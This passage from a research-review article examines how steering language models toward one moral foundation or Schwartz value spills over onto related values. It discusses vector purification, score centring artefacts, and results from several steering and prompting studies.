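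How the pairs are combined also matters. Reblitz-Richardson also took the main axis of variation among the 32 differences, a common alternative to averaging them. That axis explained only 8 to 11 percent of the variation and bore little resemblance to the probe directions.

Adding more pairs removes only accidental differences, not what all the texts for a foundation share, such as a gloomy tone or a general sense that something moral is at stake. Yu and colleagues used about 200 scenes per foundation and Hu and colleagues started from thousands of sentences, but their vectors may still raise several foundations at once.

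The next step is therefore to remove the shared component. Subtracting the average of the other four foundations does this, but a push toward loyalty may then lower the rest, as explained earlier. Alternatively, a researcher can remove only the part of the loyalty vector that lies along the other four. If every pair of vectors has the same cosine c, the purified vector needs this many times the original length to move the model equally far along the loyalty direction:

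√[(1 + 3c) / ((1 − c)(1 + 4c))]

With c = 0.26, the average in the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B, the factor is 1.09. In theory, then, removing the overlap should weaken steering only slightly, but it made steering much weaker in the 2025 personality study discussed earlier. It is unclear whether the same happens with moral foundations, because none of the three foundation experiments reports all five scores for a purified vector.

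A third approach combines several vectors in proportions that cancel the measured spillover. It relies on the vectors' effects roughly adding up, which they should for small pushes. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Vector (one unit) | Change in loyalty | Change in authority |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Authority | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Adding one unit of the loyalty vector and subtracting 1.2 units of the authority vector changes authority by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and loyalty by 1.0 − 0.36 = 0.64. With five foundations, the researcher measures the full matrix of each vector's effect on each foundation and solves five equations for five weights. The researcher should then use a second questionnaire to confirm that authority did not change, since the weights might work only for the items used to choose them.

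This approach needs vectors with clearly different effects. The loyalty and individualizing vectors in Gemma 4 changed the scores in such similar ways that combining them would cancel nearly all of their effects. The linear responses that Yu and colleagues found are more encouraging, although they tested each vector alone.

Care and purity are probably the easiest foundations to isolate, because most models represent both separately from the others and both responded strongly to their own vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The developer of the veterans' assistant has a harder task, because loyalty and authority are close together in every model studied and respond weakly in the Llama model. Suppose the assistant's loyalty vector raised authority by about 0.04 points per unit, half as much as it raised loyalty. Cancelling that increase would take roughly one unit of the reversed authority vector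 per unit of the loyalty vector, and the reversed vector would probably lower loyalty too.

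## Comparison with findings on Schwartz values

Spillover may be specific to moral foundations, or it may occur whenever someone steers a model along one of several connected dimensions. Research on basic human values can help distinguish these possibilities, because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts not only which values should rise with a target value but also which should fall.

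### Ten values in a circle

In Schwartz's theory, values are broad goals that guide a person's life, such as wealth, freedom or honesty. He sorted them into ten types, which form four larger groups.

| Group | Values | Examples from Schwartz's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Equality, social justice, honest, loyal |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Devout, obedient, social order, clean |
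| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Wealth, authority, ambitious |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Freedom, curious, daring |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement, and researchers may count it in either.

The values are arranged in a circle in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, and security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so a person who wants success will often want status too. Opposite values conflict. For example, money spent on becoming richer can't also go to people in need.

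With even spacing, each step around the circle is 36 degrees. The simplest prediction for a value k steps from the target is then:

ratio to target = cos(36° × k)

This gives 0.81 for a neighbouring value, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81 for values successively further away, and −1 for the opposite value. Steering a model toward power should therefore raise achievement and security, and lower universalism the most.

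*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) cites support for Schwartz's circle of values from over 200 samples in more than 70 countries. In this research, neighbouring values tend to correlate positively, but opposite values correlate negatively or not at all. Researchers have often drawn the circle with multidimensional scaling, which places values on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle cite evidence that this method is biased toward showing a circle, and argue that a proper test has to check the order of the correlations.

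Moral Foundations Theory does not define any foundations as opposites. Of the four accounts of spillover compared earlier, only the political profile predicts that a foundation will fall when another rises.

### Changing one group of values in people

Psychologists have run the kind of experiment on values that is missing for moral foundations. Maio and colleagues had 175 students at Cardiff University rank 16 values, four from each group, and dropped nine students who became suspicious. Most of the students then saw a made-up average ranking for their university in which one group of values took the top four places. They compared it with their own ranking and explained in writing why students might favour those values. Control participants did a memory task instead.

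The made-up ranking contained no hint about which groups were opposites. It placed the group opposite the promoted one at an average rank of 10.5 and the other two groups at 10 and 11. Afterwards the students ranked 16 other values. Students who had read about loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace ranked forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness, so even the change in the promoted group had spread to values the researchers hadn't mentioned.

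The table shows the average change in rank, with positive numbers for values that became more important.

| Promoted group | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
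| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

This is a spillover matrix for people, and it closely fits Schwartz's circle of values. In each row, the promoted group of values rose by more than two ranks, the opposite group fell by about two, and the two groups at right angles to it on the circle hardly moved.

Ranking forces some of the fall in self-enhancement, because one value can only move up if others move down. When self-transcendence rises by 2.34, the other three groups must fall by about 0.78 on average. But ranking doesn't explain why the whole fall was in self-enhancement instead of being spread across all three groups. Ranks also can't show whether students came to care less about wealth and influence or only came to care more about everything else.

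Later experiments in the same paper measured behaviour. Students who had worked with words about achievement did better at a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, while words about benevolence had the reverse effect. Solving more of a puzzle doesn't force anyone to be less helpful, so these results are better evidence of real conflict between the values than scores with a fixed total. However, experiments that prime people with words have often failed to replicate.

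### Where the foundations sit on the circle

Feldman (2021) combined five large cross-cultural samples (32,492 people in total) to see how moral foundations relate to Schwartz values. Care and fairness were associated with the dimension that runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, while loyalty, authority and purity were associated with the one that runs from openness to conservation. The correlation between a foundation and each value rises and falls in a smooth wave around Schwartz's circle of values.

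These two dimensions are at right angles, so self-transcendence and conservation are not opposites. If the individualizing cluster matches self-transcendence and the binding cluster matches conservation, steering toward loyalty should leave care and fairness roughly unchanged, because the cosine of 90 degrees is 0. Although Schwartz's theory treats some values as opposites, its prediction here is therefore the same as the two-cluster account's.

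Moral questionnaires such as the MFQ-30 don't measure the true opposites of the five foundations. The opposite of caring about others, for example, is wanting wealth and status for oneself. A loyalty prompt could greatly reduce how highly a model rates novelty and independence, and none of the five scores would reflect the drop.

The match between the theories is loose, however. *Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) compared 924 participants' self-ratings with ratings by people who knew them, and also studied 555 pairs of twins. Conservation and the binding foundations partly converged and shared much of their genetic influence. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations had a genetic link but were otherwise different constructs.

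The wording of the items helps to explain this. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* points out that care items are directly about suffering and compassion. Universalism items are about equality, wisdom, a world of beauty and unity with nature, and benevolence items are about honesty, forgiveness and true friendship. A model could become much more sensitive to pain without changing its answer about a world of beauty.

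The two theories group some words differently, so matching loyalty and authority by name would compare different things. Schwartz's survey counts "loyal" toward benevolence, along with helpfulness rather than obedience. It counts "authority" toward power, where the word means having command over others. Respect for someone else's rank is closer to conformity.

### How centring creates opposition

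People use rating scales differently, and some rate nearly everything as important. Researchers who study Schwartz values therefore often centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's own average. For n scores s_1 to s_n, the centred score is:

c_j = s_j − (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

Suppose an intervention raises one of ten values, the target, by 1 point and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average rises by 0.1, so the target's centred score rises by 0.9 and each of the others falls by 0.1. The other nine values now seem to conflict with the target, although the respondent's answers about them haven't changed.

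Centred changes always add up to zero, whatever the intervention did. The other scores must therefore fall by as much in total as the target rises, and their average ratio to the target is always:

−1 / (n − 1)

The change expected without any structure is −0.11 for ten values and −0.25 for five foundations, so only departures from this baseline are evidence about structure. An opposite value has to fall by clearly more than the baseline, and a neighbouring value has to either rise or fall by less.

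With so few foundations, centring can completely change the apparent result. The table shows the ratios for three loyalty rows from earlier sections, recalculated after centring.

| Loyalty as target | Care | Fairness | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian survey, raw | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Norwegian survey, centred | −0.61 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Angles in OLMo-2 1B, raw | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
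| Angles in OLMo-2 1B, centred | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| Gemma 4 (part that flips), raw | −0.62 | −0.60 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 (part that flips), centred | −1.50 | −1.47 | 1.10 | 0.87 |

The Norwegian row now shows the political profile described earlier. In OLMo-2 1B, loyalty had a weak positive link with every other foundation, but it now seems to have a negative link with all of them, most strongly with purity. The signs stay the same only in Gemma 4, because care and fairness had already fallen in the raw scores.

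Centring subtracts the same amount from every score, so the gap in points between the two clusters stays the same. The cluster index changes because it divides by the change in the target, which centring makes smaller. In the Norwegian row, the index rises from 0.38 to 0.94. An index from centred scores is therefore not comparable with one from raw scores.

If a model has only become more agreeable, all five scores rise equally and centring removes the change entirely, but centring doesn't remove flattening. Under the loyalty vector in Gemma 4, the part of the change that stayed the same when the vector was reversed summed to almost zero across the five foundations, so subtracting the average would have left it nearly intact.

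Scoring can also create opposition when one answer counts toward some values and against others, as it can in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026). That paper measures the ten values in language models with items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and places each item in 625 contexts. If an item about obedient children adds to conformity and subtracts from self-direction, changing the answer moves the two scores in opposite directions, and the values will look opposed regardless of how the model represents them.

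### Steering along the circle

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered models toward one value at a time and tested all the others. They divided Schwartz's circle more finely, into 20 values. For each value they took 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one neutral answer. The vectors therefore don't have opposition between values built in, as they would if the second answer expressed the opposite value.

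They compared several ways of finding a vector. Some calculate it from activations, like the differences of means described earlier. Others train it until the model gives the desired answers. For each method, they subtracted the average vector from each of the 20 vectors, calculated the cosines between the resulting vectors, and correlated these with the cosines that a perfect circle would give. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

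| Source of the vectors | Correlation with the circle, base model | Correlation with the circle, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, no steering method | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Preference training | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Training on answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Vectors derived from activations recover a good part of Schwartz's circle of values, and trained vectors recover almost none of it. The best result, a correlation of 0.51, leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank order unexplained. Its p-value is below 10⁻¹³, but this overstates the certainty because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, when they all come from the same 20 vectors.

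Neighbouring values may look alike partly because they share arguments, since most of the examples come from a collection in which one argument can carry several value labels. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with only one label, the correlations fell but stayed significant. They also held up when the researchers reworded all the questions and answers.

The spillover test measures how often a model steered toward one value picks the answer expressing another. Subtracting the unsteered rate gives a 20 × 20 matrix with 380 off-diagonal cells. Vectors derived from activations produced changes that followed Schwartz's circle, while trained vectors mostly did not, although both kinds shifted their target values about equally well. Across methods and two models, the vectors' match to the circle predicted this spillover pattern somewhat better than their effect on the target values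 did.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering suppresses opposing values, but they measured this after subtracting the average of every row and every column. Suppose a vector raises accuracy by 10 points on neighbouring values, by 6 on values at right angles and by 2 on opposites. Subtracting an average of 6 turns these into +4, 0 and −4, so the opposites get a negative score even though the model expresses them more often than before. The result is good evidence that opposites gain less than neighbours, but it can't establish that they fall.

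The individual cells are also imprecise. The researchers held out a tenth of the 200 questions for testing, so each cell is probably based on about 20 questions, and one changed answer would change its value by about 5 percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it averages over hundreds of cells.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found the circle in a different set of directions. For each value, it compares the direction when a model expresses the value on its own with the direction when a prompt asks for it, and separates what the two share from what differs. Two dimensions captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten shared directions, whereas ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22 percent. The values also formed clusters matching Schwartz's groups. The parts that differed did not form a circle, which suggests that the structure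 comes from the meaning of the values rather than from how a prompt requests them.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) includes a more direct test of opposition, which pushes two opposed values down at once. Models tended to favour one value over the other, especially when the instruction was strongly negative for both. If the values were independent, both should have fallen by similar amounts. A general rise or fall in agreement doesn't easily explain this result either, because it would move both values the same way.

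### What training on one value might do

The trained vectors also give a hint about fine-tuning, because a vector learned by gradient descent and added at one layer is close to the rank-1 adapter described earlier. One method that Abootorabi and colleagues tested even estimates how activations would shift after a single training step, and its vectors had a correlation of only 0.03 with the circle in the base model.

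If full fine-tuning behaves the same way, a developer who trains a model to give answers that express one value could shift that value as intended and still get spillover that no theory of human values predicts. Going from one vector to full fine-tuning is a large extrapolation, though, because ordinary training changes many layers and a realistic training set contains much more than short answers to questions about a value.

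General instruction tuning weakened the Schwartz circle for every method in Qwen3.5-9B, but it may not do so in other models. The effects of tuning on moral foundations differed between model families, so the weakening may have more to do with how the Qwen models are trained than with values.

### Prompts for a single value

The clearest reports that steering a model toward one value lowers opposing values come from steering with prompts. In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering GPT-4o toward power, presumably by prompt, lowered universalism by 1.10 points and raised achievement by 0.49. Four other pairs of conflicting values, including benevolence and achievement, also moved in opposite directions, and five other pairs of compatible values, including conformity and security, moved in the same direction.

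These 11 pairs are about a quarter of the 45 that ten values can form, and the theory is most definite about them. Universalism fell by more than twice as much as achievement rose, but according to Schwartz's circle, universalism, as power's opposite, should change only slightly more than achievement, its neighbour. If the scores were centred, the centring caused part of this imbalance.

Rozen and colleagues (*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, 2024) told models which of 19 values mattered most to them, then gave them a values questionnaire. Values close to the chosen one on Schwartz's circle also scored high, and those roughly opposite it scored lowest. All the models except Gemma-2-9B behaved similarly. Across the 19 prompts, the correlations between values were closer to human ones than with a plain prompt.

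A value can score lowest after a prompt without having fallen. For example, if a model rates universalism at 5 and power at 2 without a prompt, and a prompt for universalism moves them to 6 and 2, power has the lowest score but has not changed. Testing whether opposing values fell requires comparing each value with its own score before the prompt.

A third experiment failed to steer models. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added only the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions from a short Schwartz questionnaire. Names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the relevant one did. This is most likely because a value's name alone isn't an instruction to endorse it, and the models in the other two studies apparently got clearer instructions. The result still suggests that some spillover comes from adding any words at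 all.

### From care and authority to Schwartz values

One experiment in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* links the two theories directly. Yu, Yi and colleagues built a vector that runs from scenes about authority to scenes about care, added it to 14 models, and scored their answers to 21 items on Schwartz values and one on political views.

Steering toward care was expected to raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model describe its politics as more liberal.

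| Measure | Predicted change | Models with the predicted sign |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Self-transcendence (group) | Up | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | Down | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation (group) | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Conservative politics | Down | 4 of 14 |

In the six rows for values, 64 of 84 signs (76 percent) are correct. This is the best evidence so far that a vector made from moral scenes can change answers to a questionnaire from another theory, but it is weaker evidence about opposition than it seems.

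The vector points toward care and away from authority, so it can lower tradition even if steering toward either foundation alone would raise it. For example, if steering toward care alone raised tradition by 0.1 points and steering toward authority alone raised it by 0.5, the combined vector would lower it by 0.4.

The circle doesn't predict the models' fall in tradition and conformity either. Self-transcendence and conservation lie at right angles on it, and when Maio and colleagues promoted self-transcendence in students, conservation values rose slightly, by 0.38 ranks. The fall most likely comes mainly from subtracting authority and partly from the centring that Yu and colleagues applied to the value scores. They don't list power or achievement among their outcomes, though the circle does place those values opposite care.

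The count of 84 is also inflated. Self-transcendence, one of the two group scores, is the average of universalism and benevolence, so it must rise whenever both do. Without the group scores, 43 of 56 signs are correct. That is 77 percent, nearly the same share as before, but based on a third fewer results.

Conservation also includes security, which has no row of its own. Because the group score is the average of three values, the missing slope is easy to recover:

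security = 3 × conservation − tradition − conformity

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this gives 3 × (−0.515) + 0.677 + 1.205 = +0.34, so security rose while the other two values in its group fell. By the same calculation from the rounded slopes, security fell in only 8 of the 14 models, which is close to chance. The vector therefore moves obedience and tradition rather than conservation as a whole.

Even so, the result is unlikely to be luck. All four of the separately listed values moved as predicted in eight models, and all four moved the wrong way in only one, the base version of Mistral-7B. If the vector had pointed in a random direction along a single axis from tradition to benevolence, these two outcomes should have been about equally common. But the 14 models come from four families, and several of the shifts in the predicted direction are tiny, such as the slope of 0.001 for benevolence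 in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B.

Even the clear shifts are modest. At the strongest steering, universalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by about 0.07 points and conformity fell by 0.24, on a scale from 1 to 6.

Political views shifted as predicted in only four models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of relying on a single question and to the training that teaches chatbots not to state political opinions. That training may explain why four tuned models didn't move, but not why six models moved the wrong way, since four of those six are base models that never had it. The finding also counts against the idea that pushing a model toward care simply makes it answer like a liberal, because the question about political views should then have shown the effect most clearly.

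### How much of the difference lies in the instruments

Steering a language model on one moral foundation or Schwartz value rarely changes that one alone, and related ones tend to change together. Steering power also shifts achievement, much as steering loyalty also shifts authority. For both foundations and values, prompts produce a more recognisably human pattern than vectors do, perhaps because a prompt can suggest a whole person.

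The structure found in humans appears more clearly for Schwartz values than for moral foundations. Abootorabi and colleagues allow a fairly direct comparison because they built vectors for both with the same methods, using 1,200 examples based on labelled Reddit posts for the foundations. When the vectors were computed as differences of means in Qwen3.5-9B, the average cosine between value vectors was 0.39 higher within families than between opposing groups. For foundations, it was only 0.10 higher within clusters than between them. The researchers didn't test how steering toward one foundation changed answers about the others.

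The choice of comparison may account for a factor of about two in that fourfold difference. The figure for values compares opposite groups, while the two clusters of foundations correspond to groups at right angles. On a perfect circle, if the average cosine within a group is w, the average is 0 between groups at right angles and −w between opposite groups. The gap between the within-group and between-group averages is therefore w for groups at right angles and 2w for opposite groups. Halving the 0.39 for values gives about 0.2, which is still twice the figure for foundations. This correction is rough because the vectors form an imperfect circle and the foundations don't map neatly onto it.

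The findings disagree about opposites almost entirely because values and moral foundations are measured differently. Researchers who study values measure both ends of each dimension and usually centre the scores, while those who use moral questionnaires measure only one end and usually report raw scores. Fewer opposing values might fall if the scores were left raw, and some opposites might fall on a moral questionnaire if it included a scale for self-interest.

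The position of fairness is harder to explain. Schwartz places equality and social justice in universalism, three steps from conformity, and values that far apart have a cosine of −0.31. Yet most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied represent fairness closer to authority than to care. Wording could be part of the reason, because scenes about fairness often involve cheating and broken rules, while the survey items for universalism name ideals. Building fairness vectors from both kinds of text would show whether the difference comes from the models or the examples.

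A study could better test the link between the theories by steering a model with a separate vector for each of the five foundations, scoring it on both questionnaires each time, and reporting raw and centred scores side by side. If a care vector lowered the raw scores for power and achievement but did not change the score for tradition, Schwartz's circle of values would hold for moral steering. If it also lowered the score for tradition, the result would favour the political profile.

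The circle also suggests that the developer of the veterans' assistant could try adding to the prompt that the assistant thinks for itself and expects veterans to do the same. Loyalty in the sense of standing by one's comrades belongs to benevolence, and obedience belongs to conformity. These values are only two steps apart, so a prompt for loyalty may well strengthen obedience too. Thinking for oneself belongs to self-direction, which is also two steps from benevolence, on the other side, but four steps from conformity. On this theory, the addition should reduce the assistant's deference to commanding officers without weakening its loyalty much.
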